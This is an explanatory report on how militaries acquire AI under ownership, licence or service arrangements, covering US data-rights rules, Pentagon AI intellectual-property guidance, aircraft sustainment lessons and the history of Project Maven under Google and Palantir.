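# Military AI under licence, as a service, or owned by the state

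## What ownership, a licence and a service each leave in whose hands

Armed forces get much of their newest artificial intelligence from private companies. They can take over the rights to a system, license a copy, or buy access to a service that the developer or a cloud company runs. The choice settles who can alter the system, who can see what soldiers and analysts do with it, which safety conditions apply and who can switch it off. In 2025 and 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War) and its AI suppliers argued publicly over these points.

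Companies have this much say because they paid for the technology. Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that military needs and federal money drove the development of earlier weapons, whereas commercial firms develop AI mainly for civilian customers. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, cites Stanford University figures showing that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and that corporate AI investment exceeded $250 billion that year. A state can expect broad rights in a missile whose development it funded from the start, but it has much less to bargain with when a company has already built a general-purpose model with its own money.

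### The parts of a military AI system

An AI system has several parts, and different parties can hold them. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The training data are the examples it learned from. The code trains the model and runs it. Safeguards are technical limits: refusals the developer trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring. Interfaces are the screens and software connections through which people and other machines reach the model. Records of use are logs of what users asked and the model answered.

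A system that finds vehicles in drone video might be divided among four parties. The developer keeps the model's weights on a cloud company's servers, and the developer's filters check each request. The logs are also stored on the cloud company's machines. A defence contractor wrote the interface that analysts use, and the army owns the footage. Even if the army owned the interface too, the system would stop if the developer withdrew the weights.

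Evans and Conroy, two lawyers who advise contractors, note in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (2024) that a government with rights in a training dataset can train a comparable model without seeing the original model's source code. A developer that protects its weights but hands over its training data may therefore have given away most of what it meant to protect.

### Three arrangements

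In an ownership transfer, the state acquires the system itself, or rights so broad that it can use, change and pass on the system without the developer. Formal transfer of title is rare in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), written for the Pentagon's buyers, states that the creator generally remains the owner, even where the government has the widest class of rights, unless the creator formally signs ownership over. Across countries, defence contracts can give a government more when it has specially commissioned a sensitive technology. According to A&O Shearman's *Investors pay close attention to unique treatment of IP in defense contracts*, the state then either becomes the owner or gets a broad, perpetual licence that it can freely transfer.

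A licence permits a customer to use a system on stated terms while the developer still owns it. The customer typically receives a copy and runs it on its own machines.

Under a service model, the customer gets access to the system but no copy of it. US agencies often choose this route for AI. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions, covering 44 contracts and agreements, and found that most were for services. The sample was small and not meant to represent all federal buying, but the reasons officials gave would apply widely. Models need continuous checking, and some officials thought the quality of the vendor's support affected results more than that of the algorithm.

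Services and licences overlap on paper, since most contracts in GAO's sample included licences and most of those licences covered software that the vendor supplied as a service. In practice, they differ in whether the army holds a copy of the model. An army with a copy can keep running the model during a legal dispute over the terms.

### Who paid decides the rights

US defence contracts handle this through "data rights", the government's licence to technical data and software. The Pentagon's procurement rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), still contains the older wording, but since 1 February 2026 contracting officers have had to use replacement text from the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026). The new text renumbers and merges much of the old, but it keeps the principle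 that the government receives an irrevocable licence and the contractor retains every right it has not granted, as well as the four classes of rights that matter for AI.

The government gets unlimited rights to software that it paid for entirely. It may use, change and publish the software for any purpose, and may let others do the same, including the original developer's competitors.

The state gets government-purpose rights in software developed with mixed funding. Officials may use and modify the software freely within the government, but may share it outside only for government purposes. These include competitive procurement and transfers to foreign governments, but not commercial use. The period is negotiable but normally five years, after which the state has unlimited rights.

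Restricted rights apply where the developer paid for all of a program's development. The state may run the program on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it. It may pass the program to another agency if it destroys its own copies and notifies the developer. Outside contractors may work on it for a few purposes, such as fixing faults or responding to an urgent tactical situation. Contracting officers may ask for extra rights, but they may not make them a condition of winning the contract.

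A commercial licence governs software that a company has sold, licensed or offered to the public, including a model it already sells to businesses. The government takes the same licence as other customers, unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet users' needs, and negotiates for any further rights. The codified wording, in DFARS's *Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation* (2026), gives the state "only the rights specified in the license". The replacement text drops "only", but this probably changes little, because the text still bars officials from requiring sellers to give up more rights.

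For noncommercial software, officials apply the funding test to the smallest part that they can practicably separate, such as a single subroutine, so one product can carry several classes of rights. Research costs that the Pentagon reimburses indirectly, through a company's overheads, count as private money. Rights to software do not include its delivery, and the Department of Defense warns buyers in its guidebook that they must order delivery in the contract even where the state paid for everything.

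These classes mainly govern copying, changing and sharing, and nothing in the standard rights stops the state from using software it holds in surveillance or targeting. The parties can negotiate a special licence, but under the 2026 text the government may not accept less than restricted rights in non-commercial software, and a ban on particular military uses would arguably give it less than that. So a developer that wants to limit what an army does with its model needs a commercial licence or an agreement outside the standard rules.

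### A $100 million model and a $10 million adaptation

Suppose a developer trains a model with $100 million of its own money, and an army then pays it $10 million to adapt the model to drone video. The army has paid about 9 percent of the total. What it gets depends on how the engineers do the work, whether the model counts as commercial, and what the army orders in the contract.

If a developer has never offered a model to the public, and engineers train a small add-on without changing the original weights, the two parts remain separate. The army then gets restricted rights in the base model and unlimited rights in the add-on, provided the contract calls for delivery of both. The add-on is useless without the base model.

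If the engineers instead retrain the whole network on drone footage, many of the original weights shift slightly, and the private and public contributions mix. Evans and Conroy think it may be impossible to identify separable components in such a model, and the contractor generally has to prove that private money paid for the work. Officials could then claim government-purpose rights in the whole model. The definition of mixed funding sets no minimum share, so on a strict reading the army could spend $10 million and, after five years, have unlimited rights in a model that cost $110 million. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that. The definition of computer software covers programs, source code, algorithms and formulae, but does not mention weights.

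Commercial software keeps its commercial status after a minor modification. DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025) defines this as a change that leaves the civilian function largely as it was, or one of a type that sellers customarily provide in the commercial market. Cost is not part of the definition. A firm that routinely adapts its models for paying customers therefore has a good argument that adapting them to drone video is a minor modification. If so, the test of who funded the work no longer applies, and the licence alone determines the government's rights.

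The rules treat a dataset as a database, separate from software, so the original training set stays with the developer unless the army orders it in the contract. The army keeps its own footage. Rights in the labels that contractors add to the footage are less certain. If the labels count as technical data, the army gets unlimited rights in them because it paid for the work. But technical data includes only information of a scientific or technical nature, and some datasets may fall outside that definition. A careful buyer would settle the point in writing.

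The table gives the likely position under each arrangement if the contract has no unusual terms.

| Part | Ownership transfer | Licence with a delivered copy | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Army, if the developer agrees to sell | Developer owns them; army holds a copy | Developer |
| Drone adaptation | Army | Army holds a copy; its rights depend on funding and licence | Sits on the provider's servers, whoever owns it |
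| Original training data | Army, only if the sale includes them | Developer | Developer |
| Drone footage | Army | Army | Army, with copies on the provider's servers |
| Safeguards | Army can keep or remove them | Army can often remove them, perhaps in breach of the licence | Developer or cloud company controls them |
| Records of use | Army | Army | Provider, unless the contract shuts it out |

Ten million dollars is unlikely to buy ownership of the model. No developer would sell a model that cost $100 million for a tenth of that, unless it had little other use. The army could more realistically aim to own only the adaptation. LexBlog describes a US government contract clause for AI under which the government fully owns all "custom developments", including the tuning of a model's outputs for one agency. If the developer provides the model as a service, such a clause could leave the army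 owning a set of numbers that it cannot run without the developer's permission.

### Other transaction agreements, and why AI firms prefer them

Congress lets the Pentagon make some deals outside the standard procurement rules through other transaction agreements. These cover research, prototypes, or production that follows a successful prototype, on whatever terms the parties negotiate. Patent, copyright and trade secret law still apply, but the four classes of data rights do not unless the parties write in something like them. According to GAO, the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 and reported $2 billion in production agreements. In July 2025 it signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

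AI firms have reasons to prefer this route. The standard rules developed around hardware and early software, and they fit AI models poorly. Restricted rights, for instance, allow use on one computer at a time, while a large model runs across many processors and serves many users at once. The funding test depends on who paid for each subroutine, but a neural network's weights contain no subroutines.

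The purpose of the rules also suits AI poorly. George Mason University's *Implementing Responsible AI* describes the traditional aim as avoiding vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier because switching is too slow or costly. The state therefore asks for enough information to have someone else build an equivalent part. With AI it also needs to know how the system produces its results. That may mean seeing proprietary datasets or the software's design, which companies that sell standard subscriptions do not normally share. The paper proposes a custom licence for each purchase, which would give officials the access they need to judge the system and leave the rest with the company.

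Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They wanted contracts that were collaborative, quick to award and open to revision as the work went on. He concluded that other transaction agreements suit them best.

This case is easy to overstate, because a firm with a commercial product already escapes the funding test. The misfit is worst for models that a company builds or heavily reworks for the military, and for datasets, which the commercial software rule does not cover. Firms also have an interest in describing rules that favour the customer as outdated. GAO has found that other transaction agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than standard contracts.

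The army could also lose out if its $10 million went through an other transaction agreement that did not cover data rights, because it would get no rights by default. The Department of Defense tells its buyers in the guidebook that government money spent outside the standard rules does not count as government funding when officials later apply the funding test. The army could therefore pay for the adaptation, move to a standard contract for production, and find that the developer was entitled to treat the adapted model as its own private work.

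### The safety conditions a contract can carry

The freedom to negotiate terms also lets the parties include safety conditions. The eight common types differ in what it takes to enforce them.

A banned use, or use restriction, is a term that forbids the customer to use the system for a stated purpose. The drone developer might allow the army to use the system to map damaged roads but not to select targets. An "any lawful use" clause instead allows the government everything the law permits and leaves the supplier no further say. A human approval condition permits a use only if a person makes the decision. For example, an analyst might have to confirm each vehicle the model flags before anyone acts on it. Use restrictions and human approval conditions both govern what people do after the model has produced its answer. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the analyst checked each alert or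 clicked through two hundred in ten minutes, so these conditions depend on the customer's discipline and on whatever evidence the supplier gets to see.

Limits on where the model runs work differently, because a supplier can enforce them by never releasing a copy. If the model may run only in a named data centre, nobody can load it onto a drone for use when the radio link fails, so the limit on location also limits use. Retained safeguards are the developer's own refusals, filters and monitoring, which the contract keeps switched on. Control of updates decides who may change the version in use. An army may want a frozen version that it has tested, while a developer may want to push out a new one with stricter refusals or a repaired flaw. All three conditions are strong while the developer holds the only copy, but they weaken sharply once the army has the weights on its own machines, where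 its engineers can remove a filter or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

The other conditions depend on facts gathered by testing before use and monitoring afterwards. In April 2025 the White House budget office encouraged agencies to test AI before they award a contract and throughout its life. Careless buyers can lose the ability to require such testing. Officials at the US disaster agency FEMA told GAO that they had used an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test the system after award.

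Monitoring can mean checking whether the model still performs well, which guards against drift, the gradual loss of reliability that GAO lists among the risks. It can also mean checking what users do with the model, which guards against misuse. Armed forces are much less likely to welcome this second kind from a supplier, particularly when the work is secret.

Termination is the right to end the arrangement, and it is the supplier's last resort if the customer breaks the other terms. A provider can stop a service by closing the account, but a licensed copy keeps running until someone deletes it.

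Customers impose conditions too. The clause that LexBlog describes bars vendors from training their models on government data or on the outputs the government receives.

### Five questions about control

Contract labels are a poor guide to who controls a military AI system. A "licence" may or may not include a copy of the system, and an "owner" may be unable to run what it owns. The answers to five questions are a better guide.

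1. Who holds the weights? Possession counts for more than title. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, anyone who downloads them holds them.
2. Who can change the model? The answer covers retraining, removing safeguards and installing updates, and it may differ for each.
3. Who sees its use? Someone has to be able to read the records, and have permission to, before a use restriction can be more than a promise.
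4. Who can stop it? A supplier veto is a supplier's power, by contract or by technical means, to stop a particular use. A contractual veto without a technical one ends in a lawsuit, and a technical veto can take effect in the middle of an operation.
5. What remains if the parties disagree?

Under the standard US rules, a developer that regrets the sale cannot revoke the government's licence. If officials doubt a restriction that the developer has claimed, they can challenge it, but they must respect it until the last appeal ends, unless the head of the agency finds urgent or compelling circumstances. If the contract includes the clause for late orders, the state also has up to three years after accepting the rest of the work to order software that the contractor created under the contract. In the drone example, that would cover the adaptation but not the base model, which the developer built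 beforehand.

A commercial subscription offers none of this by default. The customer has what the licence gives it, for as long as the licence runs.

The Pentagon cannot count on a court to make a contractor hand over software or technical data. According to its guidebook, it knows of no case in which the US Court of Federal Claims has ordered this under a defence contract. Buyers can prepare for a break with a supplier by paying a third party to hold a copy of the software in escrow and release it on agreed conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Governments also have emergency powers, among them the US Defense Production Act and the "Crown use" powers of Britain and Australia, which A&O Shearman describes as allowing a state to use protected technology without the owner's permission. If a model is on a company's servers, the state would need a copy of the weights as well as the legal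 right to use them.

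## Rights the Pentagon did not buy, and its 2025 guidance for AI

For decades, the Pentagon has owned aircraft that it lacked the rights to repair, because the manufacturers kept the drawings and repair procedures, or the right to show them to anyone else. Much of the argument for taking broad rights in military AI comes from this experience.

### Aircraft the state owned and could not repair

GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (2006) covers seven army and air force systems. In each case the service changed its plans for maintaining or buying the equipment, then found that it lacked the technical data (drawings, specifications and manuals) or the right to use them.

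When the air force began buying the C-17 transport aircraft, it did not acquire the data for heavy maintenance because it did not expect to do that work in its own depots. In 2001 it decided that it needed the skill in-house for emergencies. The main contractor could not help because it had never acquired the rights to components made by its own suppliers. The air force had to propose partnerships to those suppliers, in which a government depot provides the building and workers and the supplier provides the data. The maker of the inertial navigation unit, which tracks the aircraft's position without outside signals, refused, arguing that the unit derived from a commercial product and that the repair data were proprietary.

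When it bought the F-22 fighter, the air force left out some data rights to reduce the purchase price and planned to have contractors do the heavy maintenance. It later concluded that it had to do some of this work in its own depots. US law requires the services to keep a core of repair capacity in government hands and lets them spend no more than half of each year's depot maintenance money on outside firms. By 2006 the air force had contracts for the data on four F-22 components, and officials worried about getting the rest.

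The C-130J transport aircraft is the closest parallel to AI. The air force bought it as a commercial item, so it received only the data that a commercial customer would normally get. The Pentagon takes a general-purpose AI model under a commercial licence on much the same principle. In 2004 the Pentagon's inspector general found that buying the aircraft as a commercial item was unjustified. The air force asked to buy more data in 2005, and the manufacturer declined. The air force then planned partnerships with about 90 suppliers, covering roughly 300 components, without knowing what it would cost to manage them.

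Missing rights also slowed production in wartime. When the army first developed armoured Humvees in 1993, it wanted only a small number and did not buy the manufacturing data. Demand then rose from 1,407 vehicles in August 2003 to 8,105 by September 2004, as roadside bombs spread in Iraq. The manufacturer would not sell the data, so the army could not quickly bring in other producers. Missing rights also raised the price of the M4 carbine, which shares 80 percent of its parts with the older M16 rifle. The developer had paid to develop the other 20 percent, so the army could not hold a competition to make the gun. The army estimated that an M4 cost about twice as much as an M16, for which it held the rights.

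The problem persisted nineteen years later. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) covers five programmes, all of which depended on single suppliers for maintenance. Mechanics on the F/A-18 fighter had tried for more than a decade to get the rights to one type of radio-frequency cable, and were taking cables out of grounded aircraft instead. In 2024 the army signed a five-year support contract for the Stryker armoured vehicle, worth about $534 million, without competition after failing to acquire unlimited rights in the base vehicle.

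The F-35 fighter has serious corrosion. Military mechanics lack the technical data to repair it without the contractor, which has too few people to respond quickly. The programme is buying data piece by piece, and as of March 2025 it was still acquiring an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts. GAO recommended in 2014 that the programme write an intellectual property strategy, a plan for the data and rights it will need over the aircraft's life. The programme released one in July 2025.

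According to one F-35 official, the data the contractor formally delivers are often out of date because they are a fixed extract from the contractor's own systems. The programme pays for access to those systems to see current data. Similarly, an army's delivered copy of an AI model would become outdated while the developer kept the current version.

US law already gives the Pentagon unlimited rights in the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training. The rule excludes detailed manufacturing or process data, and officials and contractors disagree about which repairs the rights cover. GAO asked Congress to clarify the rule. Even a clearer rule might do little for AI, because these rights do not usually extend to upgrades, and retraining a model both maintains and upgrades it.

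These five programmes are not a fair sample, since GAO chose systems with known data problems. But a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes found that half had gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or in-house maintenance, and that most could not resolve them. It is less clear whether buying the rights at the start would have been cheaper. In 2006 GAO did not assess whether the original decisions had been reasonable, and the Stryker office thought the price of the data, had it been for sale, would probably have cancelled out the savings from competition. The record strongly supports negotiating rights, or a priced option to buy them later, while suppliers are still competing for the contract, but it gives much weaker support to buying everything.

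### Why suppliers hold back

Firms that paid for a technology want to be paid when others use it, and they know that a customer with full drawings can hire a competitor. GAO reports that programmes asking for more data than they need may face higher prices or contractors that refuse to bid. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2011) puts the possible cost of technical data rights at $1 billion. Nearly half of the programmes in the Pentagon's survey thought the price they were quoted was not fair and reasonable, though this may reflect a sole supplier's leverage as much as the value of the data.

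An AI developer has more to lose than the maker of a navigation unit, because a rival with a model's weights can run the model at once on suitable computers, while a rival with drawings still needs a factory. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a 2026 review of the Pentagon's AI contracting, the lawyer Roland Trope writes that developers tend to treat the model as a black box that no customer may open. He expects many of them not to bid on contracts that demand unlimited retraining rights.

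The Pentagon's policy has also alternated. In 2001 it advised officials to set performance requirements rather than acquire detailed design data, and in 2003 it dropped a rule that programme managers must provide for long-term access to data. It replaced the 2001 guidance only in April 2025, with its guidebook on intellectual property. Programme managers have their own reason to limit spending on data, since that money does not buy more aircraft.

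Some programmes have reached compromises over data rights. For the last F/A-18s, the navy negotiated a special licence that sorts the technical data into three groups. The government may share the first group freely. It may use third parties for work that relies on the second, but the manufacturer gets the first chance at work involving new or safety-critical parts. The third consists of 20 sensitive specifications that a few officials may view on request. When the army added a new gun system to the Stryker, it scored bidders higher for offering more data rights, without making those rights a condition of winning, and received a comprehensive package. Officials are also considering licences that expire. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) raises the idea of paying to use intellectual property for a set period instead of buying the customary perpetual licence.

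An expiring licence might suit AI better than it suits aircraft. Some weapons stay in service for 40 years, but developers replace their leading models within months. An army that paid for permanent rights to one model's weights could soon be left with a model that rival models had overtaken.

### The August 2025 supplement

On 25 August 2025 the Pentagon published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a fifteen-page supplement to its guidebook. It is advice for officials who plan and negotiate contracts, and it does not change the classes of data rights.

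The Pentagon lists twelve objectives that an AI programme may have, and many stem from its problems with aircraft. Programmes may want to sustain a system without depending on the contractor or being locked in to one vendor. They may want to retrain or tune models on new data, let the government or outside partners modify the system, and transfer it to other government platforms or to allies. They may also want to use and share telemetry, the data that a system records about its own operation. The list also includes using commercially available technology and protecting intellectual property that companies developed privately. These last two aims are in tension with the others, because a company that sells a commercial model is the least likely to hand over what a rival would need to modify it.

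The supplement has a category called "Model Data", which includes a model's weights and other parameters. The Pentagon explains that these data determine whether the government can maintain a model, retrain it and change its behaviour. The supplement improves on the standard contract rules by advising officials to plan explicitly for weights, along with rights to the training data and supporting documents, if their programme will retrain a model or move it to another platform.

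A depot that removes corrosion returns an aircraft to its original condition, but retraining can also change what a model does. Engineers may retrain a model to restore its performance, for example after it starts to miss vehicles because the enemy has changed its camouflage. With different examples, they can use the same weights and code to teach the model a new task or to stop it from refusing one. An army with the technical means to maintain a model can therefore also remove its developer's safeguards. Only a contract term about the purpose of retraining can allow maintenance while forbidding the removal of safeguards.

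The Pentagon's guidance gives little advice on service contracts, although US agencies often buy AI this way. It notes, in a sentence that Trope quotes, that AI programmes may buy a service instead of a delivered product, which "may add complexity" and require a better understanding of the government's needs. Trope points out that officials who want direct access under a service contract would have to negotiate for either a remote connection or entry to the premises where the model runs.

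### Who controls retraining

Trope's main criticism is that the phrase "if the program will retrain models" does not identify who would do the retraining. It could be the developer, the government, both together, or a third company that competes with the developer. He thinks the parties need to settle this before they negotiate anything else, and that the advice does not address it.

He illustrates the danger with a model that a developer builds only for aerial reconnaissance. The Pentagon could retrain it to identify targets on an armed drone, even though the developer believed the contract prohibited this. The two sides might not be able to discuss such plans beforehand, because the plans may be secret and a new supplier can wait more than a year for a security clearance, which may be longer than the bidding lasts.

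Part of Trope's criticism does not hold up. The list of objectives includes modification "by the Government or non-Government partners" and sustainment without dependence on the contractor. An official who read both would conclude that the Pentagon wants at least the option of retraining models itself or hiring someone else to do it. Trope also reads too much into the phrase about modifying a model's behaviour, which he takes as a sign that the Pentagon is not mainly thinking of models whose performance has declined. But the line just above it concerns maintaining and retraining models, and engineers who correct a declining model also modify its behaviour. He looks closely at only three of the nine places where the supplement mentions retraining.

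It would also be odd for general advice to decide who has control in every programme. The Pentagon tells officials to record their intended uses and the licence terms they want, and to explain why. An official who did this would raise the question of control with the developer fairly early.

The rest of Trope's criticism seems right. Naming who may do the retraining does not settle who approves its purpose. The passages he quotes do not address whether a developer may refuse a new use, or whether its use restrictions still apply after the government has changed the weights. The older disputes over data rights offer little help, because they were about who could repair a system and who could compete to supply it. Trope wrote after the Pentagon had fallen out with the AI developer Anthropic over use restrictions, and he argues that suppliers will now suspect that the government wants retraining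 rights as a way around such limits. He does not attribute this motive to the drafters, whom he credits with care and foresight.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed four air force weapon programmes and found that three could not provide specific evidence of how they had defined and validated their data requirements. The Pentagon's guidance did not require them to keep such records. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested the Pentagon's route for buying software against AI scenarios and found that it covered model retraining schedules, drift and training data poorly or not at all.

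The Pentagon updated its manual on contractors' data on 21 November 2025. According to the law firm Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, the new version also applies to other transaction agreements, which many AI firms prefer. This narrows one gap by giving officials who use those agreements a common procedure for ordering and managing data.

### What a buyer can require of a developer that stays owner

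A buyer that cannot get a model's weights can still make demands about safety. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write that the contract is where a state decides what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for particular risks and failures. They recommend that states write these demands into the requirements before inviting bids, because they are harder to add once a system is finished.

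The first right is access for testing. Goussac and Boulanin argue that a state's legal duties and policy commitments require it to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. For civilian robots and autonomous systems that contain AI, UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive, requires officials to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the designers had in mind and those of military use. Officials must then test how far performance drops. A model that recognises lorries on motorway cameras, for example, may fail on lorries under camouflage nets, and an adversary may try to deceive it.

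Notice of updates matters because a test result applies only to the version tested. The Ministry of Defence calls for continuing assurance whenever someone modifies a model, which is difficult to reconcile with frequent updates. According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a policy brief by Di Cooke for CSIS, a Washington research institute, the European Defence Agency observed in 2025 that military AI needs updates faster than a full qualification process allows. Cooke proposes a quick route for routine changes, such as retraining on fresh data for the same task, and a full review for a new design or use. Suppliers would also have to give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing or materially changing a service.

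In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to arrange with AI vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for programme managers, treats the 30-day rule as part of a mandate to adopt AI at wartime speed. A month leaves little time to test a model thoroughly under military conditions. Officials could start earlier if they had access before release, but they would have to secure that in the contract.

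The developer and the army need to report failures to each other. A developer hears about faults from all its customers, most of whom the army has no contact with. The army sees its own failures, including some in secret operations that the developer may know nothing about. CSIS suggests that contracts list the events that must lead to a decision on retraining, including incident reports from operators, signs of slipping performance, and significant changes in the operating environment. Under a service contract, the army would also need the right to see usage records, which could reveal a slow decline in performance.

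Rights to test data cover both the test examples and the results. A buyer needs the developer's results to check the developer's claims. It also has reason to keep its own test examples private, since a model trained on them will score well without being more reliable. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, the documents suppliers must provide and how tests should run. Suppliers could then design for these standards from the beginning.

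A right to data is of little use without people to examine the data. GAO found that the F/A-18 office checks a 5 percent sample of each data delivery and returns the whole delivery if it finds an error. The office has rejected 80 percent of deliveries because of improper contractor markings, which can restrict how the government shares the data. One Stryker contract produced at least 1,274 items, and officials were unsure whether anyone had reviewed everything the programme received. The evidence behind an AI system could be just as extensive, and fewer officials would know how to interpret it.

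### The British directive and its missing contract terms

Of these sources, JSP 936 is the most developed attempt to turn such demands into standing policy. The Ministry of Defence issued it in November 2024, and its staff must apply it throughout the life of a system. It covers image recognition for surveillance, tools that support commanders' decisions, and language models in personnel work, but not search engines or low-risk office software. Officials may depart from a requirement that a project cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk.

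The directive binds the ministry's own staff. It describes compliance as a responsibility the ministry and its suppliers should share, but a supplier has an enforceable duty only if a contract contains one. CSIS finds that contracts lack such duties. Britain's standard defence contract conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents, but do not properly cover training data, weights or the settings a model needs to run.

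The wording of the directive supports this criticism. Officials must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which gives a supplier no figure to meet. Contract conditions "should consider" access to data, algorithms and the resulting models, so an official could consider access and then decide against it. The ministry has since produced a standard form for describing each model and guidance on assessing its risks. Officials can attach both to a contract, but neither binds a supplier by itself. Officials also have less time, because since April 2026 the ministry has put software and AI through a three-month buying process. Contracts above £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award.

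Cooke's proposed clauses cover much more than testing. Suppliers would place weights and training data in escrow, for release to the ministry if they failed or refused access. They would provide the tools for moving a system to another provider, and disclose which outside models their product contains and in which countries it runs. The ministry would designate the official who decides on routine retraining and pass larger changes up a chain of approval. Trope finds a similar arrangement lacking in the American advice.

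A ministry could get such clauses more easily from a small firm that builds a model for it than from a company that sells one hosted model to millions of customers. A large developer has little reason to deposit its most valuable asset with a third party for one defence contract, and it will not retrain the shared model whenever one army's conditions change. It could charge that army for maintaining a separate version. The ministry has the best chance of getting either concession before it chooses a supplier. GAO identified this in 2006 as the point when the American services had the most leverage over the makers of their aircraft.

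## Project Maven, from Google to Palantir

The disputes over aircraft and vehicles were about repair, production and price. In 2018 the Pentagon faced a different problem, when the staff of one of its AI suppliers objected to the military purpose of the work. The supplier was Google, and the work was Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, as CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

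### Google's eighteen months

Google signed its contract in September 2017, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune published as *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Its software was to label objects in the footage as cars, buildings or people. Google worked through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, and The Intercept (2018) reported that it did so to conceal its role. Google's executives played the project down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

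More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven and promise that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that once Google delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. About 12 people resigned, according to Android Authority (2018).

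On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not seek another contract. The Washington Times (2018) reported that day that she described the existing one as an 18-month deal that would end in March 2019, with "no follow-on". Later accounts often blur these dates. CSIS writes that Google withdrew in 2018, although Google let the contract run until the following year. Trope dates the staff letter to 2019, but news reports from the first days of June 2018 already mention it.

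That same month, Pichai wrote that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas. Within three years, the company was detecting corrosion on navy ships from drone images, supporting air force maintenance and supplying cloud security to a Pentagon office. Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

### Why the contract ran to its end

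The signers wanted Google to cancel immediately, but it probably had no right to. The contract is not public, but if it followed the standard procurement rules for defence, it included a disputes clause. Under that clause, a contractor that thinks the government has broken the terms submits a claim to the contracting officer, who decides it. The contractor can appeal, but in the meantime it must "proceed diligently with performance" and comply with the officer's decisions. If it stops work, it is likely to be in breach itself. Commercial contracts seldom require a seller to keep working during a dispute.

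Google does not seem to have had grounds for a legal claim against the Pentagon. Nobody reported that the Pentagon had broken a term of the contract, and employees' objections to a project do not release their employer from it. Stopping work could also have hurt Google's chances of winning later contracts, because officials report on each contractor's performance at least once a year and consult these reports when they choose suppliers.

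Trope, who makes this argument, treats Google as the main contractor. *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*, a Reuters report in Firstpost, says the main contractor was ECS Federal. If so, the disputes clause bound ECS Federal directly, and Google's duty to continue work came from its agreement with ECS Federal. Main contractors usually write such agreements to match their own obligations, so the practical result was probably much the same.

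Google breached nothing by letting the contract lapse, since no rule requires a company to bid for more work. The Pentagon also had nine months to find another contractor.

### What Palantir built, and who owns it

Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over soon afterwards and has been the project's main industry partner since. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision firm Clarifai also worked on it. The platform Palantir built, Maven Smart System, does far more than label video.

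Maven gathers satellite images, drone footage, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one map. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst can check the labels. A user then picks a target, and the software ranks the weapons and aircraft that could hit it by factors such as flying time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve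 the targets.

Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies, although Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded its development. Under the funding test, that money might have given the government broad rights. But the army buys Palantir's products as commercial software, so the licence determines what the government may do with them.

The state does hold some parts of the system. The government owns the intelligence that goes into it, and until 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, managed the production of computer-vision models for Maven. Another Pentagon office paid for Palantir's licences. If the Pentagon broke with Palantir, it could probably keep its data and at least some of those models, but it would lose the software that connects them to each other and to the weapons.

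### The contracts

In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised that ceiling to $1.3 billion a year later.

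The army's enterprise agreement is a separate and larger arrangement. On 31 July 2025 the army merged 75 contracts into one framework, under which it and other Pentagon agencies can buy Palantir's commercial products for up to ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) capped spending at $10 billion but made no commitment to spend that much. It expected volume discounts, faster purchasing and an end to resellers' fees.

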